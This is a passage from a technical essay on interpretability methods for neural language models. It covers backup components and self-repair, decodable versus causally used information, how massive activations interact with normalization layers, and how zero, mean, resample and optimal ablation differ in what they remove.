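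*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes this situation, in which both copies act at once, from one in which a backup becomes active only when the first copy is missing. Ablating components one at a time will never reveal such a backup, because it does nothing while the original works.

Large language models do contain such backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the change in the score of the token that the intact model preferred. The direct effect is the change when all later layers keep their original outputs, and the total effect is the change when those layers recompute. For most prompts and layers,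 the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect damage to one layer to also damage the layers that depend on it. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more.

Part of the compensation comes from feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred token's score and lower it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restore about 70% of the lost score. Researchers who had earlier seen backup behaviour in GPT-2 suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a component can be important even if ablating it has a weak effect. Their experiment covers whole layers and factual recall, so it does not show how often single coordinates have backups.

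They also give a toy model that shows how ambiguous a null result is. A component $x$ copies an input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$. Under self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x$ equals $u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ equals $u$ with or without $x$. Under erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so $y$ is always zero. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but $y$ depends on $u$ only under self-repair, where the intact model passes $u$ to the output through $x$. A test of whether a model uses a property therefore has to do more than change one component and let everything else adjust. It also has to hold the backup fixed or change all the copies together, and check that the intact model's output depends on the property.

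However, recovery after an ablation doesn't prove that the model has a second copy of what was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that the final normalization layer contributes to self-repair. Removing a component can shrink the hidden state, so normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies any remaining evidence for the right token.

### Information that nothing reads

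Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for information that a model carries but does not use. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of correctly nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the last bracket still open. The nesting also defines depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree. In the string ([{}]), depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The models closed 98.2% to 100% of brackets correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

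Linear probes on the final layer predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with a correlation of 0.35. Sharma and colleagues call both strongly decodable, but this overstates the result for distance, because always guessing the average would have given a smaller squared error than the probe did. Depth was easier to decode in four harder variants of the task, where the probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth.

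They then removed the directions the probes relied on by setting the hidden state's components along them to zero. Removing the depth direction caused no drop in accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, they removed increasing numbers of dimensions from the 64-dimensional hidden state and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Change in accuracy, distance directions (points) | Change in accuracy, random directions (points) |
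|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −30.1 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

Here the random control was harmful and the target was harmless, the reverse of the result in BERT. Random directions probably overlap with those that encode the type of the bracket to be closed. Blocking one attention link in the second layer, from the closing bracket to the last open one, lowered accuracy by 96.7 points in the harder variants, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

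The claim that the models do not use depth and distance is too strong, however. Sharma and colleagues also removed the same kind of directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which token to draw on. Attention to the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They accept that attention probably does use this information. The two results are consistent if the first removal came too late to affect attention, since the probes read the output of the final block, after attention has run. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that a model can carry information at a point where no later step needs it.

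Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same pattern in a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. The model reads its answer from one special token. In the final layers, a linear probe predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy from any token that covered an object. Yet replacing such a token with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer, apparently because the special token no longer takes information from the others at that stage.

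The middle layers showed the opposite mismatch. Probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, but transplanting one of these tokens from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The transplanted token showed the same object in both images, so only the second object can have made its internal values differ. The token must therefore have carried information about the second object in a form that the linear probe mostly missed. A successful transplant is thus evidence of content even when a linear probe fails.

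Language models provide less controlled examples. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on trials where the model gave the wrong one, with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a model that judges facts truthfully or deceptively and split its activations into separate features. Removing features that only the probe used changed the model's answers much less than removing features that both the probe and the model used.

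### A value that marks the first token

Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of every text and is close to zero at every other token. The massive activations of LLaMA2-13B are similar, since they occur only at the first token.

Whether such a coordinate is constant depends on which tokens one averages over. Across first tokens only, $m_j$ is 1,000 and $d_j$ is zero, so the coordinate carries no information. Across all positions of a 4,096-token text, $m_j$ is about 0.24 and $d_j$ jumps to almost 1,000 at the first token. The coordinate then identifies that token perfectly, but the mutual information is only about 0.003 bits per token, because guessing that a token is not the first is almost always right even without the coordinate.

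There is a good case for calling this content. The coordinate distinguishes the first position from all the others. If later attention layers treat the first token differently because of it, they are using that distinction, which satisfies the definition with position as the property $Z$.

One objection is that the network may only need a large constant somewhere, not a marker of position, and the first token is a convenient place for it because every text has one. If removing the value made the model misidentify where a text begins, that would suggest the value had been serving as a position marker. A general collapse at every later token fits the objection better but does not prove it, because the later computation may depend on locating the first token.

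On balance, the coordinate has content about position if later layers respond to the difference between tokens, and it has none about the text. The word "information" alone does not distinguish these two kinds of content. The distinction is harder to apply in LLaMA2-7B, which also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. The position of that token depends on the text, so the location of the value carries a little information about the text even if its size does not.

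### Necessary to these weights or necessary to the task

$N_j(v;\theta)$ holds the weights fixed. A stronger claim would be that no network of the same design could do the task as well with the coordinate stuck at $v$:

$$\min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\theta'}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_j=v))\big] > \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\theta'}(x)\big].$$

Ablating a finished model does not test whether a network could learn to work without the ablated part. BERT recovers when it is fine-tuned after the zeroing, which suggests that it could, at least for the GLUE tasks. Sun and colleagues trained models whose attention layers had extra key and value vectors that serve as explicit biases, and these models did not develop massive activations. Zeroing those activations destroys LLaMA2-7B's performance, but a network with another place for the constant does not come to depend on them.

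One can rewrite the temperature formula $F = 1.8C + 32$ as $F = 1.8\,(C + 17.8)$, which has no constant at the end. Only the first version needs the 32, but both need an offset somewhere. Similarly, a network may need a bias in its attention without needing that bias to be in dimension 1415.

Retraining a network to work without a dimension doesn't show that the dimension lacked content, though. A network with 768 coordinates can usually move what it keeps in one of them to the others, whether that is a constant or a detailed record of the text.

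### The case for a broader notion of content

Some researchers would not accept that a constant has no content when everything depends on it. Baker and colleagues describe work in philosophy and neuroscience that ties the content of an internal state more to its normal effects than to its causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a functionalist version of this idea, in which a state acquires content by standing in the right causal relations. Without further conditions, this version would also give content to a bias, which is as much a part of the computation as any other number and may have a specific function, such as keeping a unit off until the evidence is strong enough.

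A constant can hold information about the training data. If 1% of emails are spam, a spam filter should give a message with no telling features log-odds of $\ln(0.01/0.99)$, or about −4.6, and training will store roughly this value as a bias. The bias is the same for every email, so it carries no information about any particular one. But it reflects how common spam is, and a filter trained on mail with a different spam rate would have a different bias. The definition of informativeness above excludes this kind of information because it keeps the weights fixed and varies only the input.

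The narrower definition is better for explaining how a model handles different inputs, because a value that never changes can't by itself explain why a model interprets one sentence correctly and another incorrectly. Such a value also can't misrepresent a particular text, and Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a third criterion for representation, alongside information and use.

Baker and colleagues hold that different notions of representation serve different aims and that no single one is correct. Someone who wants to compress a model may reasonably treat an indispensable constant as meaningful, since rounding it badly would ruin the predictions. But in that sense, a dimension can be meaningful even if it has the same value for every text the model reads.

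## How zeroing one coordinate changes all the others

If a normalization layer follows, setting one coordinate to zero changes every number the later weights receive, because the layer divides all the coordinates by a single number computed from all of them. This side effect can be very large for an outlier dimension, and it occurs even if the outlier has the same value for every text.

### Rescaling under RMSNorm

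Let $O$ be the set of outlier coordinates, $A$ the sum of their squares, and $B$ the sum of the squares of all the others:

$$A=\sum_{j\in O}h_j^2, \qquad B=\sum_{i\notin O}h_i^2 .$$

RMSNorm divides the intact state by $s=\sqrt{(A+B)/d}$. With the outliers at zero it divides by $s_0=\sqrt{B/d}$, where $d$ stays the same because a zeroed coordinate still counts. Every other normalized coordinate therefore grows by the factor

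$$c=\frac{s}{s_0}=\sqrt{1+\frac{A}{B}} .$$

The learned scale $\gamma_i$ multiplies the coordinate both before and after the change, so it cancels. In a state of 4,096 coordinates without outliers, zeroing an average coordinate would scale the others up by about 0.01%. Zeroing random dimensions as a control therefore barely changes the divisor.

Before the learned scales are applied, the output of RMSNorm always has length $\sqrt{d}$, so zeroing an outlier changes only the normalized vector's direction. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is exactly $1/c$.

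### The first token of LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues measured the two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts. They average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Both belong to the first token, so $A$ is about 8.8 million. Calculating the factor also requires the size of the other 4,094 coordinates at that token. Suppose their root mean square is 0.5, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Then $B$ is about 1,024, and

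$$c=\sqrt{1+\frac{8{,}808{,}000}{1{,}024}}\approx 93 .$$

In the intact model, normalization divides every coordinate by 46.4. The outliers become 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.011. Zeroing both outliers reduces the divisor to 0.5, so the same ordinary coordinate becomes 1.0. The new normalized vector is almost perpendicular to the original, at an angle of 89.4 degrees.

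As long as the outliers dominate, the factor is roughly 46.4 divided by the assumed root mean square.

| Assumed root mean square of the other coordinates | Growth factor after zeroing both outliers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 232 |
| 0.5 | 93 |
| 1.0 | 46 |
| 2.5 | 19 |
| 5.0 | 9 |

A value of 0.5 seems reasonable for most coordinates, since the median magnitude in the one hidden state that Sun and colleagues list for the model is 0.2, and only 1% of the values exceed 1.1. But a few moderately large values could dominate $B$. The fifth-largest value in that hidden state is 156.9, and Sun and colleagues do not state which token it belongs to. If it sits at the first token, the factor falls from 93 to about 19. If the next 95 largest values are there too, it falls to between 5 and 14. The factor of 93 is therefore illustrative, but the ordinary coordinates grow at least fivefold even in this unfavourable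 case.

The outliers naturally vary far less than zeroing changes them. When the larger one is a standard deviation above its mean, the divisor rises by about 4% and the normalized vector turns by little more than one degree. Each outlier's standard deviation is 5.5% of its mean, as one would expect if the two rise and fall together. In that case, a one-standard-deviation change in both changes the divisor by 5.5% but leaves the normalized outliers unchanged, because the division cancels the change they share.

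Sun and colleagues zeroed these values together. If they had zeroed only the larger one, the smaller would still have dominated the divisor, and the ordinary coordinates would have doubled. Zeroing only the smaller would have raised them by 16%. An experimenter might therefore find that zeroing both values does far more damage than the sum of the damage from zeroing each alone, and infer that each value held a backup copy of the other's information. The shared divisor would produce this pattern even if neither value held any information.

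### The scale route and the offset route

After normalization, a weight matrix reads the vector. Let $W_j$ be the column of the matrix that multiplies coordinate $j$, with the learned scale already included. The result changes from $y$ to $y_0$, and the difference has two parts:

$$y_0-y=\underbrace{-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j\in O}W_jh_j}_{\text{offset route}}+\underbrace{\frac{c-1}{s}\sum_{i\notin O}W_ih_i}_{\text{scale route}} .$$

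Through the offset route, the matrix's output loses each outlier's contribution, $W_jh_j/s$. If that contribution is nearly constant, losing it has the same effect as deleting a linear layer's bias. Through the scale route, the contribution of every other coordinate grows by a factor of $c$, even though those coordinates were not edited directly.

The loss recurs in every matrix that reads the coordinate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where massive activations begin and end. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward network of layer 2 writes them to the residual stream, and that of layer 31 cancels them with values of similar size and opposite sign. In between, attention and feed-forward networks normalize the stream 58 times. Their contributions to these coordinates are usually two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations.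 Zeroing them after layer 2 therefore affects all 58 normalizations, unless the altered state leads a later layer to write new massive activations. The factor $c$ is exact only for the first normalization, because after that the other coordinates also differ from those in the unmodified run.

In the worked example, the two routes change the matrix's input by about the same amount. The part of the normalized vector that disappears has a length of 64, and the part that remains grows from 0.7 to 64. Which route changes the output more depends on the weights. The offset route is probably substantial in LLaMA2-7B, because Dewage and colleagues found unusually large query weights on dimension 2533 in all 32 layers. Measuring perplexity after zeroing gives only the combined effect, but an experimenter could isolate the offset route by holding the divisor at its old value.

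Other interventions change an outlier coordinate without rescaling the rest. Reversing its sign reverses the offset but leaves its square, and therefore the RMSNorm divisor, unchanged. Zeroing the coordinate after the normalization, just before the attention projections, also leaves the divisor unchanged. Dettmers and colleagues appear to have zeroed the coordinate at this point in their experiment on attention probabilities, so the change they recorded probably did not come from rescaling.

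Both parts of the formula can be large even when $h_j$ is constant. When $h_j$ varies, they can also carry information, because $h_j$ changes the divisor for every other coordinate. Finding that zeroing the outlier does damage by changing the scale therefore does not show whether the outlier carried information.

### LayerNorm also shifts the mean

Under LayerNorm, zeroing an outlier changes the mean as well as the divisor. Let $S$ be the sum of the outliers, and let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation after the zeroing. Since $\mu-\mu_0=S/d$, an ordinary coordinate becomes

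$$\frac{h_i-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{S}{d\,\sigma}\right).$$

The first factor corresponds to $c$. The same term is also added to every ordinary coordinate, so the change is no longer just a multiplication.

Suppose a model with LayerNorm had the values from the LLaMA2-7B example, and its ordinary coordinates averaged zero. The two outliers would raise the mean to 0.256, so LayerNorm would map an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to −0.001. If both outliers were zeroed, it would map the same coordinate to 0.4. Every coordinate between 0 and 0.256 would change sign, and about a fifth of the coordinates would fall in that range if their values followed a bell curve. If the two outliers had the same sign, almost half the coordinates would change sign, because the outliers would no longer partly cancel in the mean.

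A coordinate zeroed before RMSNorm stays zero, but LayerNorm changes it to $-\gamma_j\mu_0/\sigma_0+\beta_j$. Zeroing a coordinate before LayerNorm therefore does not set the corresponding input to the next weight matrix to zero. When the mean after zeroing, $\mu_0$, is small, that input is roughly the learned bias $\beta_j$.

### BERT: offset first, scale later

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$, which LayerNorm applies after dividing by the standard deviation. Because BERT is post-norm, the next attention layer receives the edited vector without normalizing it first. Its queries, keys and values each lose the term $W_ih_i$, but the other coordinates of its input don't change.

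Zeroing a coordinate first rescales the others half a layer later, when BERT adds the output of attention to the edited vector and normalizes the sum. The edit changes the mean and the divisor used to normalize all the other coordinates.

A rough calculation suggests that this second effect is small. The average scale in layer 11 is 0.817, so a typical coordinate of that layer's output has a magnitude of about 0.8, and the 766 ordinary coordinates contribute about 511 to $B$. If the normalized values at dimensions 308 and 381 lie between −1 and 1, their outputs are at most 2.34 and 1.42 in magnitude, so $A$ is at most 7.5 and zeroing both dimensions raises the others by at most 0.7%. A 10% increase would require zeroing a single coordinate with a magnitude of about 10. This estimate leaves out what attention adds to the sum, and real tokens may have larger values in these two dimensions.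 In a sample passage, Kovaleva and colleagues saw dimension 308 stand out in most layers and dimension 381 in layers 7 to 10.

Unless the values are much larger than this estimate assumes, rescaling explains little of BERT's collapse, which must come mostly from the missing contribution $W_ih_i$. That contribution includes both the constant offset and any variation with the text. The shared divisor also cannot explain why zeroing both dimensions does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In LLaMA2-7B, rescaling has as large an effect as removing the offset at the input to the next weights. An explanation of one model's collapse may therefore not apply to the other's, even though their losses look similar.

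### What normalization does to a token with massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also work out what later layers receive from a token with massive activations in the intact model. The normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so none of its coordinates can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. An activation in the thousands is therefore reduced to a moderate number before it reaches the attention weights. The vector is also sparse, because a few coordinates supply nearly all of its length and normalization pushes the others close to zero.

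Third, the vector is nearly the same at every such token. Massive activations keep almost fixed ratios to one another, so when one token has larger ones than another, the normalization removes the difference. For example, Sun and colleagues list a hidden state whose four massive activations have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two probably belong to one token and the last two to another, since the ratio within each pair is about 1.7. The first pair is about three times as large as the second, but if the other coordinates again have a root mean square of 0.5, RMSNorm gives the pairs nearly equal magnitudes, 55.1 and 32.5 for the first and 55.0 and 32.7 for the second.

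Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked the claim on LLaMA2-7B by comparing the hidden states of such tokens before and after the feed-forward network that creates the massive activations. The states pointed in various directions before the network, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it. Sun and colleagues had seen the same convergence in the normalized vectors of LLaMA2-7B and of Phi-2, a Microsoft model that uses LayerNorm. In their example, the attention weights were applied to nearly identical vectors for the word "Who" and a line break.

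The other coordinates of the residual stream still hold whatever the early layers wrote there, including traces of the first word's identity. But while the massive activations last, every later layer reads these coordinates at about a hundredth of their usual strength. Once layer 31 cancels the massive activations, the last layer can read the other coordinates normally again. The model presumably needs this because it also has to predict the second token from the first token's hidden state.

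Zeroing the massive activations exposes the hidden coordinates about 29 layers early. These coordinates grow by a factor of 93, but this only brings them to a size of about 1, which is normal for the normalized vector of an ordinary token. The later layers therefore receive a vector at the first token that resembles an ordinary token's. In the intact model, the attention key at the first token lies in a space of one or two dimensions and barely depends on the text. After the zeroing, the key depends on the word, as other keys do, and attention heads that used the fixed key as a default target (an attention sink) lose it. The resulting state is off-distribution because the first token never has a vector like this in the intact model, even if each number in the vector is within the normal range.

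BERT shows a milder version of the same masking. Its output vectors point in similar directions. Kovaleva and colleagues suspect that the outlier dimensions cause this, because the vectors spread out much more evenly when those dimensions are set to zero. A large shared component had made the differences between tokens hard to detect with any measure based on direction. But BERT's attention weights take the unnormalized vector as input, so they receive these differences at full strength with or without the outliers.

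### Training without a shared divisor

If massive activations work by dominating the divisor, they should be less useful in models without a shared divisor. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training seven-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. In one model, they replaced each normalization with DynamicTanh, which squashes every coordinate separately, so changing one coordinate doesn't change the input that the next weights receive from the others. The largest activation fell from 3,818 in the standard model to 153, while perplexity stayed about the same, at 10.0 compared with 10.1.

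The result is consistent with the explanation but does not rule out others. DynamicTanh also flattens large inputs, so a huge value has hardly more effect than a moderately large one, and this alone would make training less likely to produce huge values. Another variant kept RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward network and added a second RMSNorm after it. The inputs to each network still had a shared divisor, but the model's largest activation was only 520, at a perplexity of 9.8. Limiting what each network can add to the residual stream is therefore also enough to prevent the most extreme values.

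In another run without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and perplexity was slightly worse at 10.4. The bound of $\sqrt{d}$ helps explain why the larger activations brought no benefit. When a few coordinates already supply nearly all of the vector's length, tripling them hardly changes what the next layer receives.

### Ablations that act almost entirely through the scale

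The clearest evidence for the scale route comes from single neurons, the entries of a feed-forward network's internal vector. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. After the final normalization, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 Small this matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to nearly zero. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to those directions, with unusually large weights.

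Such a neuron contributes almost nothing directly to the logits, so it has almost no effect through the offset. When it becomes more active, it typically lengthens the hidden state, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The order of the candidates stays nearly the same, but the model becomes less confident. For example, a token whose logit is 2.4 higher than another's is 11 times as likely, and dividing all the logits by 1.2 reduces this to 7.4 times.

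Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average over 25,600 tokens. They measured the change in loss twice, once with normalization as usual and once with the normalization divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some it removed all but a small fraction. They also found entropy neurons in models from other families, including LLaMA2-7B.

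Entropy neurons also show how an effect on the scale can involve content, because their activation changes with the text and the model uses that change. When a passage repeats itself, these neurons make the next-token prediction less certain, which limits the loss if the passage then continues differently. A nearly constant outlier can act through the same divisor without conveying any information about the text.

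In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's LayerNorms, a standard deviation that differs from token to token, with a fixed average. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. This took 500 steps for GPT-2 Medium. On web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the resulting model had a loss of 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The original trained weights thus depended heavily on the changing divisor, but the model could be fine-tuned to perform almost as well without it.

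The next experiment ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium by replacing their activations with the average. The loss changed noticeably in the original model, but the effect disappeared in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning accounts for part of the difference, because the control's loss also changed less than the original's. The result is also nearly guaranteed by the math. Without LayerNorm's changing divisor, the path from the last layer to the logits is linear, so a neuron that writes only in directions the unembedding matrix maps to zero cannot affect the logits. The experiment therefore confirms that these neurons had no other important path to the output.

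The divisor also matters for components that do affect the logits directly. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues subtracted the head's output from the final hidden state and measured the change in the correct token's logit, first with the divisor updated and then with the old one. The two measurements differed by 49% of the average effect, while in the model without LayerNorm they agreed exactly. The consequences for prediction are smaller than this figure suggests, because a new divisor scales all the logits alike and leaves their order nearly unchanged. Still, about half of a head's apparent direct effect can depend on whether one updates the divisor.

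The same paper reports that in GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, nearly ten times the length at other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. During fine-tuning, an extra loss term penalized differences in hidden-state length between tokens, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that term. They suggest that the model evened out the lengths because no normalization was left to do so.

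GPT-2 can therefore do nearly as well without an oversized first token if its other weights have time to adapt. This does not show how much of the damage from zeroing massive activations in an unmodified model comes from the scale, because the experimenters did not zero any outlier dimensions. Zeroing them in the modified model would also be a poor test, since fine-tuning has already removed most of the excess.

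## What zero, mean and resample ablation each remove

An experimenter can replace an outlier with values other than zero. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, and McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts. Each replacement removes something different, so the same dimension can look necessary in one experiment and irrelevant in another.

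### Three replacement values

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the collection of inputs that supplies the replacement. The three common choices for coordinate $j$ are

$$\text{zero: } v=0, \qquad \text{mean: } v=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}}[h_j(x')], \qquad \text{resample: } v=h_j(x') \text{ with } x'\sim\mathcal{D}.$$

The coordinate can be split into a constant and a variation, $h_j(x)=m_j+d_j(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes the variation and keeps the constant. Resample ablation also keeps the constant but replaces the variation with another input's, giving $m_j+d_j(x')$. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) likewise observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation of whole components delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what stays the same.

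Mean and resample ablation also differ in what the experimenter averages. Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the model on the result. Resample ablation runs the model once for each replacement and then averages the damage:

$$\text{mean: } N_j\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[h_j(x')]\big), \qquad \text{resample: } \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[N_j(h_j(x'))\big].$$

The effect of resample ablation has to be averaged over a fair number of draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt.

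In the simple linear model with squared error, $N_j(v)=w^2[(v-m_j)^2+\mathrm{Var}(d_j)]$. So the expected damage is $w^2[m_j^2+\mathrm{Var}(d_j)]$ for zero ablation, $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d_j)$ for mean ablation and $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d_j)$ for resample ablation. The table applies these formulas to three coordinates, in units of $w^2$.

| Coordinate | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
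| 1,000 for a singular subject, 1,001 for a plural one | 1,001,000.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Zeroing the coordinate that encodes number does about four million times as much damage as replacing it with its mean, and almost none of that damage has to do with number. For the coordinate that averages zero, the two methods are identical. So zeroing can be a reasonable way to remove ordinary coordinates but a poor way to remove outliers.

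Resampling does twice the expected damage of using the mean because it removes the input's own variation and adds unrelated variation from another input. A mean taken over only $n$ inputs still contains some of their variation, so its expected damage is $w^2(1+1/n)\mathrm{Var}(d_j)$, which equals that of resampling when $n=1$ and approaches that of the true mean as $n$ grows.

If zeroing a coordinate does no harm, the trained model needs neither its constant nor its variation for the measured output, unless another part of the model compensates. Of the three replacements, only zero supports this conclusion. If zeroing does harm, the later weights depend on the coordinate not being zero, but the result doesn't show whether they need its constant, its variation or both.

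If mean or resample ablation does no harm, the model can do without the coordinate's variation across $\mathcal{D}$, unless a backup component compensates for its loss. The model may still need the coordinate, because these ablations leave its constant part in place. If zeroing ruins the model but mean ablation leaves it intact, as Sun and colleagues found for massive activations, the damage came from losing the constant. A harmful mean or resample ablation suggests that the variation matters, but the replacement value may also have disrupted later layers.

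### Deletion, spoofing and the optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two sources of damage. They ask how well a trained model could perform on a task without a given component if everything else stayed fixed. The component's replacement value must then be statistically independent of the current input. They call any method that meets this condition total ablation, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation. Adding random noise to the original value doesn't qualify, because part of the original remains.

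Replacing a value can do harm by deleting input-specific information that later computation needed. It can also do harm by inserting information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then process the input as if it were a different input. If the inserted value contradicts what the other components carry, the model may instead process the input in a way it never processed any training input.

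All total ablation methods delete the same thing, namely everything the component carried about the particular input. If one of them does less damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \Delta(a), \qquad \Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x\mid \mathrm{do}(h_j=a)),\,M(x))\big].$$

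Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, so the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablation moves the model from its own predictions, whether or not those were correct. Optimal ablation replaces a component with $a^*$, and no total ablation can do less damage. If a method draws its replacement $A$ at random, independently of the input, its expected damage is $\mathbb{E}_A[\Delta(A)]$, which cannot be smaller than the minimum $\Delta(a^*)$.

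In the linear example above, $a^*$ is the mean, but the two can be far apart when later layers are not linear. Suppose a coordinate is 10 for the 10% of statements that are true and 0 for the rest, and a later layer outputs "true" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5. The mean is 1, so under mean ablation the layer outputs "true" for every statement and is wrong 90% of the time. Under resampling it is wrong 18% of the time, because that is how often a true statement gets its replacement from a false one or vice versa. Under zero ablation it is wrong 10% of the time, and no constant does better. Spoofing therefore accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points of error under mean ablation.

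Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model should complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. On their account, about 89% of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

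They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same prompt with other names. Because only the names change, the new value rarely conflicts with the rest of the computation. Component rankings under optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with those under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.590 for zero ablation. This reasonably supports the view that optimal ablation reduces spoofing, although counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because its replacement depends on the input and can leak some of the information it should delete.

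Optimal ablation can overestimate or underestimate the damage from deleting a component. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so they may miss the best constant. Even the best constant may convey misleading information if no value is neutral for the later layers. Both problems make the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low, because the constant for a whole attention head or feed-forward block is a vector of many numbers fitted to one task. That vector can't contain the name in a particular prompt, but it can contain information that helps with all of the prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a name.

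If a coordinate always equals 50, optimal ablation replaces it with 50 and does no damage. All the damage from zeroing it therefore counts as spoofing, even though zeroing removes a value the model cannot work without, because deletion is defined to cover only information specific to an input. Optimal ablation is a good test of whether a coordinate's variation matters, but it cannot show whether the model needs the constant value.

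Spoofing, where a replacement makes the model treat one input as another, inflates measurements of a component's importance, but it is useful evidence that a coordinate carries content. For example, Huang and Chang's transplanted token changed the model's count to that of the image the token came from. Nonsense output does not provide this evidence, so it helps to record how the output changes after resampling, as well as how much worse it gets.

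### The averaging set

Mean and resample ablation are fully defined only when the experimenter states which inputs and token positions the mean or the replacement values come from. This choice can determine the result for a coordinate that is large at only a few tokens.

At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the larger massive activation averages 2,557. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens and the coordinate is close to zero at every other token. Its average over the text is $2{,}557/4{,}096\approx0.62$, so replacing 2,557 with this mean is practically the same as zeroing it. The normalization divisor shrinks and the other coordinates grow by practically the same amount as after zeroing. An experimenter could call this mean ablation, see the model break, and conclude that the variation between texts is important, although the experiment mainly removed the constant.

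Replacing the value with one from a random token does, on average, about 99.98% as much damage as zeroing, because the new value is close to zero in 4,095 of 4,096 draws. Only a replacement from the first token of another text preserves the constant.

| Replacement at the first token | New value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The constant and the variation between texts |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.62 | Practically the same |
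| Random token from another text | Near 0 in 4,095 of 4,096 draws | Practically the same |
| Mean over first tokens | 2,557 | The variation between texts |
| First token of another text | About 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 | The variation between texts, which it replaces with another text's |

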